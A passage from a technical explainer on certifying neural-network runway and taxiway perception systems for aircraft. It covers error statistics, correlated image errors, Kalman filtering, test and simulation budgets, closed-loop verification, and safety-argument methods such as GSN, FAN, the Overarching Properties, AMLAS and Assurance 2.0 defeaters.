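**margin = 5.7 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of images)**

With a cautious standard deviation of 5 and a million images, the margin is 5.7 × 5 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.029. With this margin, the chance that any of the limits is wrong is about one in ten million.

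The million images were hypothetical. The project collected no separate test set, and each of its validation sets had about 2,000 images. With 8,000 images, the margin would be about 0.32, which is larger than any of the averages the test is meant to confirm. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million real images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that twenty people would need about six weeks to label them.

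The analysis also left out one runway because the network's errors there were biased and would have shifted the height guidance. That may be reasonable for illustrating a method, but a safety case would have to include the runway, since consistent errors on a runway are the kind of hazard it is meant to cover.

The guarantee also covers the average error and its spread, whereas accidents come from rare large errors. The analysis uses the average and spread to estimate the chance of a large error by assuming that errors follow a bell-shaped curve, but the measured errors departed from that curve mainly at the extremes.

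#### What the input monitor's figures mean

The study's out-of-distribution monitor rejects a crop if the networks' combined uncertainty is too high. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on validation images and on false detections from flight, which were crops with no runway.

| Setting | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| Chosen | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| Loose | 99.1% | 87.6% |

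Recall must be the share of good crops that the monitor accepted, because it rises as the monitor becomes more lenient, whereas the share of bad crops caught would fall. Precision is then the share of accepted crops that were good.

Neither figure is the miss rate that a risk budget needs, and precision depends on the mix of good and bad crops in the test. If the test had equal numbers of each, the monitor accepted 1.4 per cent of the bad crops at the chosen setting. If it had ten times as many good crops as bad ones, the same precision would mean that the monitor accepted about 14 per cent of the bad ones. The test also does not show whether the monitor would reject a crop in which the runway is present but the networks misjudge its shape.

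### Why successive images are not independent tests

A light aircraft takes about 100 seconds to fly from 2 nautical miles to 0.3, during which the camera records 600 images. Each image is almost the same as the one before, so if the network is wrong on one, it is likely to be wrong in the same way on the next. For estimating an average error, the useful number is roughly:

**independent samples = number of images ÷ number of images over which errors stay correlated**

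If the errors stay correlated over about 50 images, the approach provides 600 ÷ 50 = 12 independent samples.

Balduzzi and colleagues measured this correlation. Averaged over the real approaches in the training set, the correlation time was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds, or 16 to 21 images, for the five quantities they list. An approach therefore holds about 30 independent samples. On one validation approach, the correlation time for one quantity was 6 seconds, which would leave about 17 independent samples.

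Even these counts are too high for causes of error that last throughout an approach, such as the position of the sun, because all the images from one approach then count as a single sample. All the landings on one runway likewise count as a single sample of any error caused by a peculiarity of that runway.

Losing track of the runway can be much more likely when missed detections come in runs. The tracking software drops a runway after a set number of consecutive misses. The study's calculation treats each image as independent. If the network misses the runway in 10 per cent of images and the limit is ten misses in a row, the chance of losing track within five minutes is about one in six million. If the miss rate is still 10 per cent but the misses come in runs that last ten images on average, and a run is equally likely to end at each image, the system will lose track about seven times in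 the same five minutes.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from a project between EASA and Daedalean, analyses a system for detecting other aircraft that uses a tracker much like this one. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete assessment would include the correlations.

### What a Kalman filter removes

The landing system smooths its positions with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a prediction. For each new image, the filter predicts the aircraft's position from its previous estimate and a model of how aircraft move. It then shifts the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement:

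**new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)**

The gain is between 0 and 1. It is small when the measurement is much less certain than the prediction, so one bad image has little effect. Over many images, errors to the left and to the right largely cancel.

A lasting bias does not cancel. If every measurement is 2 metres too far left, the estimate and the next prediction also shift 2 metres left. The difference between prediction and measurement is then close to zero, which looks like good performance. Monitoring that difference, as suggested in the study, can reveal sudden errors but not a steady one.

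A simple average shows the limit:

**typical error = √(bias² + random error² ÷ independent samples)**

With a bias of 2 metres and a random error of 4 metres, a single image has a typical error of 4.5 metres. Averaging 12 independent samples reduces this to 2.3 metres, and averaging 600 reduces it only to 2.0 metres.

The filter's design assumes that measurement errors average zero and are independent from one image to the next, but the study's own figures contradict both assumptions. For four of the six image quantities, the guaranteed range for the average error excludes zero. A plain average over two seconds, or twelve images, would reduce independent errors by 71 per cent. If the correlation between errors instead fades steadily with a correlation time of 3 seconds, the same average reduces them by only about 18 per cent. The filter's calculated uncertainty would also be too small, because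 the calculation treats correlated errors as independent.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the Kalman filter on two simulated approaches, one straight and one curving about 200 metres to each side. They ran each approach 20 times, drawing random image errors from the distribution they had estimated. Without a filter, the positions were very noisy on the curved approach. A two-second moving average helped but left some outliers. The Kalman filter greatly reduced the noise and left no large outliers on either approach, so it handles the errors it was designed for. The simulated errors were independent from image to image, so the test could not measure how well the filter handles the longer-lasting errors found in real approaches.

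Later work has improved parts of this analysis with a corner check (Valentin and colleagues) and heavier-tailed error curves (Klushyn and colleagues), but neither removes a consistent bias.

### How many landings a test needs

A team could skip the chain and count failures over whole landings. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent landings without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large *n*, it is very close to:

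**upper limit on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n**

The table shows how long a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each landing four times a day, would take to collect the evidence.

| Failure rate to show | Landings with no failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | About a week |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | About two years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | About 2,000 years |

A single test aircraft making 20 landings a day would need about four years to make the landings in the first row. One failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the team would then need about 47,000 landings in all to show 10⁻⁴. If the team retrains the network after the failure, the count starts again because the network is new.

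The landings must also be independent and resemble those in service. Thirty thousand landings on one runway in fine weather would show little about other runways or about rain. Counting images as landings is especially misleading. If a team tests 50 approaches of 600 images each and finds no errors, the failure rate per approach could still be about 6 per cent, but using all 30,000 images in the formula would make the rate seem to be below 10⁻⁴.

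Testing can therefore support a figure of around 10⁻⁴ for the network, but only with great effort. Other parts of the system have to provide the rest of the required risk reduction.

### What simulation can add

Simulation makes it possible to repeat rare conditions and deliberately dangerous situations. One form generates images and runs the real network on them, which tests the whole chain but is slow. At three minutes a run in He and Schumann's simulator, three billion runs would take one computer about 17,000 years. The other form, which Balduzzi and colleagues used, generates no images and draws the network's errors from a measured distribution. Each run takes almost no computing time, but this method cannot reveal an error that the original measurements missed.

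A team can use simulation more efficiently by testing each condition separately and weighting the results by how often the condition occurs:

**risk per landing = sum of (share of landings in each condition × failure rate in that condition)**

In this invented example, a failure is a sustained network error, and the rates are 95 per cent upper limits.

| Condition | Share of landings | Simulated failures | Upper limit on rate | Contribution per landing |
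|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 95% | 0 in 300,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low sun, dry runway | 4% | 0 in 30,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low sun, wet runway | 1% | 30 in 3,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 14 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and nine-tenths of it comes from the rarest condition. Because the total adds three separate 95 per cent limits, its confidence level is at least 85 per cent.

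The team then multiplies each row by the monitor's miss rate in that condition. If the monitor misses one error in 100 in the first two conditions but half the errors in the third, a wet runway in low sun, undetected errors occur in about 7 landings in 100,000. Forbidding landings in the third condition would cut this to about 1.3 in ten million, if the system or crew can recognise it reliably.

All this depends on the simulator reproducing the network's errors and the aircraft's motion realistically, which takes more than attractive images. The team should recreate real approaches in the simulator, with the same path, sun and weather, and compare the network's errors on the real and simulated images. The average, spread and duration of the errors should agree in each condition. Failures known from flight should also appear in the simulator, and the simulated aircraft should respond to steering,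 wind and delays as the real one does. Balduzzi and colleagues used a separate set of simulated validation images to judge how close their simulation was to reality, but did not treat performance on it as a prediction of performance in flight.

The number of real approaches also limits what the comparison can show. If a team recreates 300 real approaches in the simulator and finds no serious disagreement, the simulator could still be seriously wrong on up to 1 per cent of approaches. Running three billion simulated landings would not reduce that 1 per cent. Simulation is therefore much more useful for finding failures and comparing designs than for proving a very low failure rate.

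### Following errors through the steering

The last two steps of the chain form a loop. The autopilot moves the aircraft, which changes the next image and so the network's next error. For example, an autopilot might correct a fifth of the aircraft's apparent sideways deviation each second. If the network suddenly places the aircraft 4 metres too far right, the autopilot moves it 0.8 metres to the left if the error lasts one second, 2.7 metres if it lasts five, and 3.9 metres if it lasts fifteen.

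The loop can also make a network's faults less important. One of He and Schumann's two centreline networks had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made substantial errors when the drone was far to the other side. Both kept the drone on course satisfactorily, which He and Schumann attribute to the robustness of the controller. An error that occurs only far from the centreline matters little if the aircraft rarely gets there, but an error on the centreline matters more because the aircraft will settle on the wrong line.

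#### A model built from measured errors

TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analysed it in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) without modelling the camera or the network's internal calculations. They divided the aircraft's position into five zones and its heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers, and counted how often it confused one zone with another. The table gives the results for heading.

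| True heading | Network's answer: left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages became the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading, a simple controller turns the aircraft or keeps it straight, and the aircraft moves to a new zone. The program PRISM then calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centreline) or turns more than 35 degrees away from the centreline.

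Păsăreanu and colleagues show the resulting probabilities only as graphs, but the first steps can be calculated from their tables. For an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the chance of a needless turn at the first step is 39 per cent, and the chance of exceeding 35 degrees within two steps is about 1 per cent. These figures are high partly because the model is coarse, with only three headings, so two right turns in a row exceed the limit. The figures illustrate the method and are not a forecast for Boeing's aircraft.

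The team also added an internal-state monitor, which checks for patterns associated with errors. It accepted 82 per cent of the images, and the network was more accurate on those. If only the accepted images are used, the chance of exceeding 35 degrees within two steps falls to about 0.4 per cent. If the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row.

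The model has the same weakness as Daedalean's filter test, because it draws a new, unrelated error at every step. If each image has an 18 per cent chance of rejection, three rejections in a row occur only 0.6 per cent of the time in the model. But an image taken a moment later will often have the same problem, so aborts could be much more common in real flights.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state two further assumptions, that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change over time. They calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but the calculation could cover only four steps within its two-hour limit. The calculation also left out mistakes that never appeared in the data. For example, the network answered "right" for none of the 2,101 images with a left heading, but by the 3 ÷ *n* rule it could do so as often as about once in 700.

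*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses one part of this problem by building separate TaxiNet models for bright and dark conditions. The chance of failure was low when the scene stayed bright. Pooling the data into one model would have hidden this dependence on light. Separate models also allow darkness to last from one step to the next, which is closer to conditions on a real taxiway.

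#### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Another approach is to try to prove that the aircraft stays safe for every image the camera could plausibly produce. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Katz, Corso and colleagues, applied this approach to a small taxiing network. They trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the image's appearance. Joining the two networks gives a single calculation with four inputs instead of 128 brightness values. A verification program can then find limits on the steering command for a range of positions and appearances at once, and work out where the aircraft could go next.

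*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists several simplifications that the proof required. The team reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, and replaced the original generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it. The proof therefore applies to the smaller network, which approximates a generator that itself approximates the camera.

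The two extra numbers in the older generator have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which lighting or weather a proof covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. It reproduced unseen images more faithfully than the older generators, which had up to 130 times as many parameters.

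Akinwande and colleagues ran their improved verification method only on a car's emergency braking system. The method settles a case by either proving a group of starting positions safe or finding a failure among them, so a settled case is not necessarily safe. With an older generator, it settled every case, including the 38 per cent that the best previous method had left undecided. With the new generator and colour images, it settled over 80 per cent. For aircraft taxiing, they tested only the quality of the generated images.

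Unlike the probabilistic models, this kind of proof covers lasting errors without assuming independence, because it allows the conditions to take any value in their ranges at every step, including the same difficult value throughout. But it covers only the conditions that the generator can reproduce, and Akinwande and colleagues trained their generator on simulated camera images. Even with a complete proof, the team would still have to estimate how often a real camera records something outside those conditions, such as dirt on the lens or worn paint.

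## Writing the safety argument

By this stage, a team has test results, failure rates and fault trees, each covering part of the system. It still has to connect them to the safety claim in a way a reviewer can follow and challenge. *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)* (Holloway, 2023) defines an argument as an attempt to convince others of a conclusion, and a premise as a statement the writer thinks the audience believes. If the reviewer doubts a premise, the team has to support it with a further argument, and repeat this until it reaches evidence the reviewer accepts.

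### Two notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents an argument as a diagram. Rectangles hold the claims, which GSN calls goals. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller ones, and a circle holds a solution, which is an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context and assumptions, and a small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished. For a claim about the runway system's monitor, the diagram might contain these elements:

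- **Goal 1:** The monitor raises an alarm in time for at least 99 per cent of hazardous errors in low sun.
  - **Context:** A hazardous error would take a wheel off the runway if the autopilot followed it.
  - **Strategy:** Argue from a test on a sample of errors.
    - **Goal 2:** The monitor raised an alarm in time for all 300 hazardous errors in the test.
      - **Solution:** The test report.
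    - **Goal 3:** The 300 errors are independent of each other and typical of low-sun errors in service. (Unfinished)

Holloway, who works at NASA, designed FAN for plain text, so it needs no drawing software. The same argument in FAN uses a few fixed phrases, shown here in bold:

**Believing**
- The monitor raises an alarm in time for at least 99 per cent of *hazardous errors* in low sun.

Two premises justify the claim. The first is that the monitor raised an alarm in time for all 300 *hazardous errors* in the test. The second is that these errors are independent of each other and typical of low-sun errors in service.

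**with these bindings**
- *hazardous error*: an error that would take a wheel off the runway if the autopilot followed it

**unless**
- Most of the 300 errors came from the same few landings.

The last part lists defeaters, statements that could lead a reader to reject the conclusion. FAN also has the phrase "is required by", for arguments whose conclusion must be true if the premises are. That phrase would be wrong here, because 300 successes in a row support the 99 per cent figure with only 95 per cent confidence.

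GSN shows at a glance that Goal 3 has no evidence. In FAN, a reader has to notice that no other argument supports the second premise. FAN, however, gives the writer an obvious place to record doubts. A team can use both notations. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) wrote its arguments in a form based on FAN and then converted them to GSN, turning each claim and premise into a goal.

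An argument can follow the rules of either notation and still have a false premise. One of Holloway's examples concludes that a team has identified an aircraft's hazards and characterised them adequately. Its five premises include the claim that the assumptions about how the crew will respond are accurate. For the runway system, that premise would need a substantial argument of its own, because the pilot may have less than three seconds to respond.

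### The Overarching Properties

A notation does not determine which claims the argument should contain. The Overarching Properties are one answer. A group of specialists from industry and government, working with the FAA, tried to reduce the many objectives in existing standards to a small set, and presented the result publicly in 2016. A product has to possess all three properties:

- **Intent:** The written requirements record, correctly and completely, what the stakeholders need. Those needs include the ones that come from regulations and the safety assessment.
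- **Correctness:** The finished product does what the written requirements call for, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** If any part of the product goes beyond what the requirements call for, it does no unacceptable harm. Harm is unacceptable if it undermines the safety assessment.

Familiar goals of machine learning each involve more than one property. Daw and Holloway use robustness as an example in *From Skepticism to Understanding*. How much disturbance the network must tolerate is a requirement, so it belongs to Intent. The tests that show the network tolerates it, and the reasons those tests are enough, belong to Correctness. Generalisation divides in the same way, and what happens outside the tested range belongs to Innocuity.

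#### The premises and their evidence

In their 2026 study for the FAA, Paul and colleagues at GE set out premises that would establish each property for a component made up of a trained network and an input filter. They leave the choice of evidence to the applicant. The table lists the premises in paraphrase, with suggested evidence for the runway alignment system.

| Property | Premise | Evidence for the runway system |
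|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct and complete | A review against the hazard assessment, covering both distance and angle |
| Intent | Engineers can verify every requirement | A test plan with a pass mark for each requirement |
| Intent | The development data suit the operating conditions and contain no wrong or malicious samples | A comparison of the images with the ODD, checks on the labels, and records of where the images came from |
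| Intent | The component does not use the network outside its intended scope | Requirements for the input filter, and a review of its design |
| Correctness | The team trained the network by the planned process on the approved data | Training records, and a second training run that gives the same network |
| Correctness | The qualification data represent the operating conditions | A comparison with the ODD, condition by condition |
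| Correctness | The trained network meets its requirements on those data | Error rates and error durations in each condition |
| Correctness | The version on the aircraft's computer also meets them | The same tests on that computer, plus tests with unsuitable images |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component | A review of the worksheet, and simulator searches for new failures |
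| Innocuity | Requirements on the component or on later parts mitigate each failure condition | A link from each condition to a requirement, with an analysis showing that the requirement is enough |

The qualification data must also be independent of the development data. Gariel and colleagues would prefer an independent party to collect the qualification data, but accept images from separate flights as the minimum.

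The assurance level determines how much of this an applicant needs. The 2023 study applied an earlier version of the premises to a level D system, a battery monitor for a flight recorder's backup power supply. It omitted the premises about wrong or malicious training data and about training on the approved data. Both concern low-level requirements, which developers of conventional level D software do not normally have to review. Most of the evidence for the other premises was a reviewer's check of a document. A level A system needs every premise and much stronger evidence.

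Paul and colleagues want a plan, agreed in advance, that is as detailed as the one an applicant would write for DO-178C. They propose verifying the network twice, once after training and optimisation and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. Other methods also examine the intermediate versions. The GE team believes its other premises make these extra checks unnecessary, but has not tested that belief on a real product.

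#### Hybrid certification

The new kind of argument covers only the network and its filter, the parts that need it. The cameras' image processing, the flight management system and the autopilot can be conventional products, which the applicant can get approved under ARP4754, DO-178C and DO-254, the standard for airborne electronic hardware. Paul and colleagues call this a hybrid approach, and it fits the FAA's policy of using existing standards wherever they work.

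In return, the argument has to make assumptions about the parts on either side:

- **Before the network:** The camera units process images identically in development, qualification and flight, and the team responsible for them verifies this.
- **After the network:** The flight management system meets every requirement that the Innocuity argument relies on. The network's team has to show that these requirements exist and are sufficient. Another team shows that the finished system meets them.

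All three properties must also use the same description of the system and its operating conditions. An argument would be unsound if it showed Correctness for dry runways and Innocuity for a system that also lands on wet ones.

#### Why Innocuity is the hard property

In conventional software, a reviewer can look for code that isn't needed to meet any requirement, then have it removed or show that it is harmless. Reviewers can't do this for a neural network, because nobody can match its weights to requirements.

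Paul and colleagues therefore argue indirectly. If some unidentified part of the network could cause unacceptable harm, the resulting behaviour would be a failure condition of the component. But the safety assessment has identified every failure condition, and requirements mitigate each one, so no such part can exist, whatever the individual weights do. In 2023 the team called this an ad hoc solution, needed because they had no way to identify the parts of a network.

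In the earlier version, the component's own requirements had to mitigate every failure condition. The runway system showed that this was impossible, because a network cannot detect its own mistake on an ordinary image. The 2026 version therefore also allows requirements on later parts of the system, such as the ten-cycle rule for the flight management system.

The logic is sound, but the first premise is very hard to establish. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete for a system operating in the real world. Their list for the runway system is deliberately incomplete, so their example does not yet establish Innocuity.

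A failure of the second premise is easy to miss when every failure condition has a tested requirement. Suppose the network's team lists "all three networks make the same error" as a failure condition and gives the ten-cycle rule as its mitigation. The software team then shows, under DO-178C, that its code follows the rule. But the rule reacts only to disagreement, so the shared error still reaches the autopilot. The reviewer has to ask whether each mitigation would work, and the hybrid approach needs someone responsible for the whole system to answer.

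#### Are the properties too abstract?

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the properties as too abstract to be a complete means of compliance without further refinement. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets applicants use the properties for technologies that no standard covers. They list fourteen case studies, five of which involve AI. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues, 2025) covers three of those five and reports that the strategies differed with the technology. The argument for a visual landing system concentrates on training data, performance and out-of-distribution detection. The argument for a collision avoidance network, which approximates a table of known answers, combines formal verification with a safety net in flight.

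The case studies show that engineers can write such arguments for varied systems. They are weaker evidence that an authority will accept the result, because Daw and Holloway report no approval of an AI product on this basis. The group behind the Overarching Properties tried to write criteria for judging whether a product possesses them, but gave up after case studies in 2018 exposed problems. The applicant and the authority therefore have to negotiate the objectives as well as how to meet them, which takes more work and expertise on both sides than using an established standard with known objectives.

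Applying the properties is a good way to expose gaps in requirements and data. According to Daw and Holloway, later work on the battery monitor established Innocuity but could not fully show Intent or Correctness, because the data did not represent real use well enough. The Innocuity result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument, in which Innocuity depends partly on Correctness, so a reviewer should ask what replaced the missing support.

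The structure can also hide how likely an accident is. The 2023 study defines a premise as a statement that is either true or false, and the GE team recorded its premises as true or false in a format meant for assembling safety cases automatically. But a premise such as "the qualification data represent the operating conditions" is usually true only to some degree, and the risk of an accident depends on that degree. Daw and Holloway advise against automating these arguments until people agree on what makes one sufficient.

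### An argument organised by hazard

A second way to structure the case is to start from each hazard and explain what prevents it, what detects the problem if prevention fails, and what restores safety after detection.

Engineers often draw this kind of argument as a bow tie diagram, with the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They place safeguards, called barriers, along the lines connecting them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives part of a bow tie for an aircraft that follows the runway centreline using a camera and a neural network. The hazard is that the aircraft strays further from the centreline than allowed, and the consequence is a runway excursion. The two causes shown are a controller that steers away from the centreline for no reason and markings that are hidden or not visible.

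That diagram covers only an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway, at dusk, in poor visibility and with no crosswind. Other conditions need their own diagrams, because a barrier that works in one may fail in another. Suppose the barrier is braking, which slows the aircraft by 1.5 metres per second every second on the wet surface, and the aircraft is pointing 2 degrees off the centreline. From 25 knots, it would stop in about 55 metres and drift 2 metres sideways. From 60 metres per second, just after touchdown, it would need 1,200 metres to stop and would drift 42 metres, which is beyond the edge of the runway.

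The same reasoning leads to requirements on the network. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) starts from the aim of avoiding excursions. To follow the centreline, the aircraft must point along it and stay within a set distance of it. Engineers can derive from those conditions the properties required of the network's estimate of sideways distance, such as the 4-metre error limit in the earlier example.

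This structure makes it obvious when a cause has no barrier, or when the aircraft's safety depends on a single one. It also suits a risk budget, because each barrier can have a failure rate. Its main danger is that barriers drawn separately look independent, even though glare, for example, can defeat two of them at once. A bow tie also provides no evidence for the network's own error rate, which needs a separate argument about data, training and testing.

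### AMLAS for the machine-learning part

The University of York's method for that argument is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. For the runway network, they would be roughly as follows:

1. **Scope.** The team takes a safety requirement from the system's hazard analysis, such as a limit on sustained errors, and describes the network's role and surroundings.
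2. **Requirements.** It turns this into requirements for performance, such as the 4-metre limit, and for robustness, such as keeping to that limit in glare.
3. **Data.** It specifies and collects the images, and argues that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** It trains the network and records the reasons for its design choices.
5. **Verification.** It tests the network against the requirements, using images that played no part in development.
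6. **Deployment.** It installs the network and shows that the safety requirement still holds in the complete system.

Each stage produces evidence and a piece of argument, which the team writes by filling in a GSN template. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues had earlier proposed reusable templates like these in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. A team can use much of the same evidence for EASA's learning assurance. AMLAS adds an explicit reason why each piece of evidence is enough.

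AMLAS makes it easy to follow a requirement from a hazard to the images that test it, but it starts from the system's hazard analysis. A team could complete all six stages for the published runway requirements, which omit the sideways distance, and produce a well-argued case for a network whose distance estimates nobody had checked. A team using a template also risks filling every blank without asking whether the reasoning suits its system.

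The three structures serve different purposes, so a team can combine them. For the runway system, the hazard-based argument is the natural top level, because the authority's limits apply to failures of the aircraft. AMLAS can support the claim about the network's error rate. The Overarching Properties help the team check for missing requirements and unmitigated failures, and provide a basis for discussing approval with the FAA.

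### One branch, from the operating conditions to recovery

One claim the runway system needs is that undetected wrong lateral guidance does not lead to a runway excursion. "Undetected" here means that the perception component presents the wrong guidance as valid. If it meant that nothing on the aircraft detected the error, a monitor could not support the claim, because the claim would exclude any error the monitor caught. No one can show that such guidance will never lead to an excursion, so the claim needs a rate, which is no more than one excursion in a billion landings.

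In this invented design, the aircraft lands on runways 45 metres wide and a level C network provides the guidance. A level A monitor tracks the aircraft's position with a satellite receiver and surveyed runway coordinates. If the aircraft reaches the switching limit, the monitor hands over to a level A fallback that follows the airport's radio beam. The risk is:

**excursions per landing = rate of sustained errors × (share the monitor misses + share where recovery fails)**

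If the network makes a sustained error in one landing in 10,000, the monitor and the fallback can each fail in 5 of every million such errors:

**10⁻⁴ × (5 × 10⁻⁶ + 5 × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹**

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions:** The system steers only inside the ODD | A list of surveyed runways, and tests of the software that checks runway, speed, sun height and reported visibility | The paint and the weather have not changed since the last survey or report |
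| **Prevention:** Inside the ODD, the network makes a sustained error in at most 1 landing in 10,000 | About 30,000 test landings without a sustained error, and a review of the data and training | The test landings are independent and include enough of the hardest permitted conditions |
| **Detection:** The monitor misses at most 5 in a million sustained errors | Failure rates for the receiver and monitor, a self-test on every approach, and tests with deliberate errors | The runway survey is accurate and the receiver's stated error limit is right |
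| **Recovery:** The fallback fails to keep the aircraft on the runway in at most 5 in a million handovers | Equipment failure rates, simulations across speeds, headings and winds, and flight tests | The tyres grip at least as well as in the simulation |
| **Independence:** Nothing that causes a network error also defeats the monitor or the fallback | A common-cause analysis covering sensors, power, software, data and weather | The list of shared causes is complete |

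Under the Overarching Properties, the first row depends on a correct statement of Intent, and the second is a claim of Correctness. The other three rows support Innocuity by placing requirements on later parts of the system. The safety argument also needs a separate branch for loss of steering, because each handover leaves the aircraft with one fewer source of guidance.

Failures in the first row also add to the total. Suppose one landing in 10,000 takes place outside the ODD without anyone noticing, and the network always makes a sustained error there. The rate of sustained errors doubles, and so does the risk, to two in a billion, which is twice the target. The team would have to make such landings rarer or reduce the failure rates of the monitor and the fallback.

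The team cannot support the monitor's figure by counting misses, because that would take about 600,000 sustained errors without a miss. But this monitor does not use the image, so its misses come from the receiver, the survey or its own equipment, which engineers can analyse with established methods. The main concern is a hidden fault. If the monitor's hardware fails once in 100,000 hours and passes a complete self-test six minutes before landing, the chance of a hidden fault is about one in a million. Without a recent self-test, the chance could be far higher. Rules like those He and Schumann wrote for the network's outputs might raise an alarm sooner, but the team takes no credit for them in this branch, because He and Schumann's study gives no miss rate.

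The assumption about grip turns out to be the weakest part of the branch. The radio equipment is unlikely to break in the half-minute the fallback needs it, but a slippery runway can defeat a fallback that is working perfectly. Wet runways also produce glare, which makes network errors more likely, so the two problems tend to occur together. If one sustained error in ten happens on a runway too slippery for the planned recovery, the risk becomes:

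**10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per landing**

That is ten thousand times the target, even though the network, the monitor and the fallback all meet their own sub-claims. The team has to replace the assumption with a claim it can support. It could add a minimum runway grip to the ODD, calculate the switching limit for that grip, and forbid landings on runways that airports report as more slippery. The first row of the branch would then need evidence that these reports are reliable.

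## Reviewing the argument and keeping it valid in service

In the example branch, the argument failed on a slippery runway even though the network, monitor and fallback each met their own sub-claims. A reviewer's main task is to find such defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, before the aircraft enters service.

### Looking for defeaters

The 2024 paper *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* sorts defeaters by what they attack. Suppose a team claims that its network makes a sustained error in at most one landing in 10,000, and supports this with 30,000 test landings without a sustained error.

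- A **rebutting** defeater gives a reason why the claim is false. For example, the network follows a dark line of tar that runs beside the centreline on some runways.
- An **undermining** defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the recorder dropped images whenever the computer was busy, so the test may have missed errors.
- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, all 30,000 landings used runways that also supplied training images, so they show little about other runways.

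Undercutting defeaters are the easiest to miss, because every document the reviewer opens is in order.

Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing and assessing safety cases that formally includes defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argued that each step should be deductive, so that the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. This forces the team to write down conditions it might otherwise leave unsaid, such as "the test landings are typical of landings in service". Such a condition is known as a sideclaim, and much of the remaining doubt is usually about whether the sideclaims are true.

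Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how to handle an objection. A reviewer attaches a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Someone then investigates, and the doubt ends in one of three ways:

- The team refutes it, and keeps the record for later reviewers who may have the same worry.
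- The investigation confirms it, and the team changes the argument or the aircraft, for instance by adding a monitor.
- The team accepts it openly as a residual risk, which it may do only if the risk is small enough.

Until then, the challenged claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to raise doubts about their own work too, because people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

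A long list of refuted defeaters can still mislead. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and a team could fill its list with weak objections that it knows it can answer. The paper recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each defeater, what they assumed, and how much it could weaken the argument. A reviewer short of time should read the dismissed defeaters first.

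### Matching evidence to conditions and tracing shared assumptions

A reviewer can find many undercutting defeaters by comparing the conditions in a claim with those in the test log. Suppose the claim covers rain, but only 40 of the 30,000 test landings were in rain. Forty landings without an error are consistent with a failure rate of about 7 per cent. If one service landing in 20 is in rain, rain alone could cause a sustained error in one landing in 280, which is 36 times the claimed rate.

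Shared assumptions are harder to find because they usually appear in different documents. The reviewer can list each sub-claim's assumptions with their sources, then look for sources that appear more than once.

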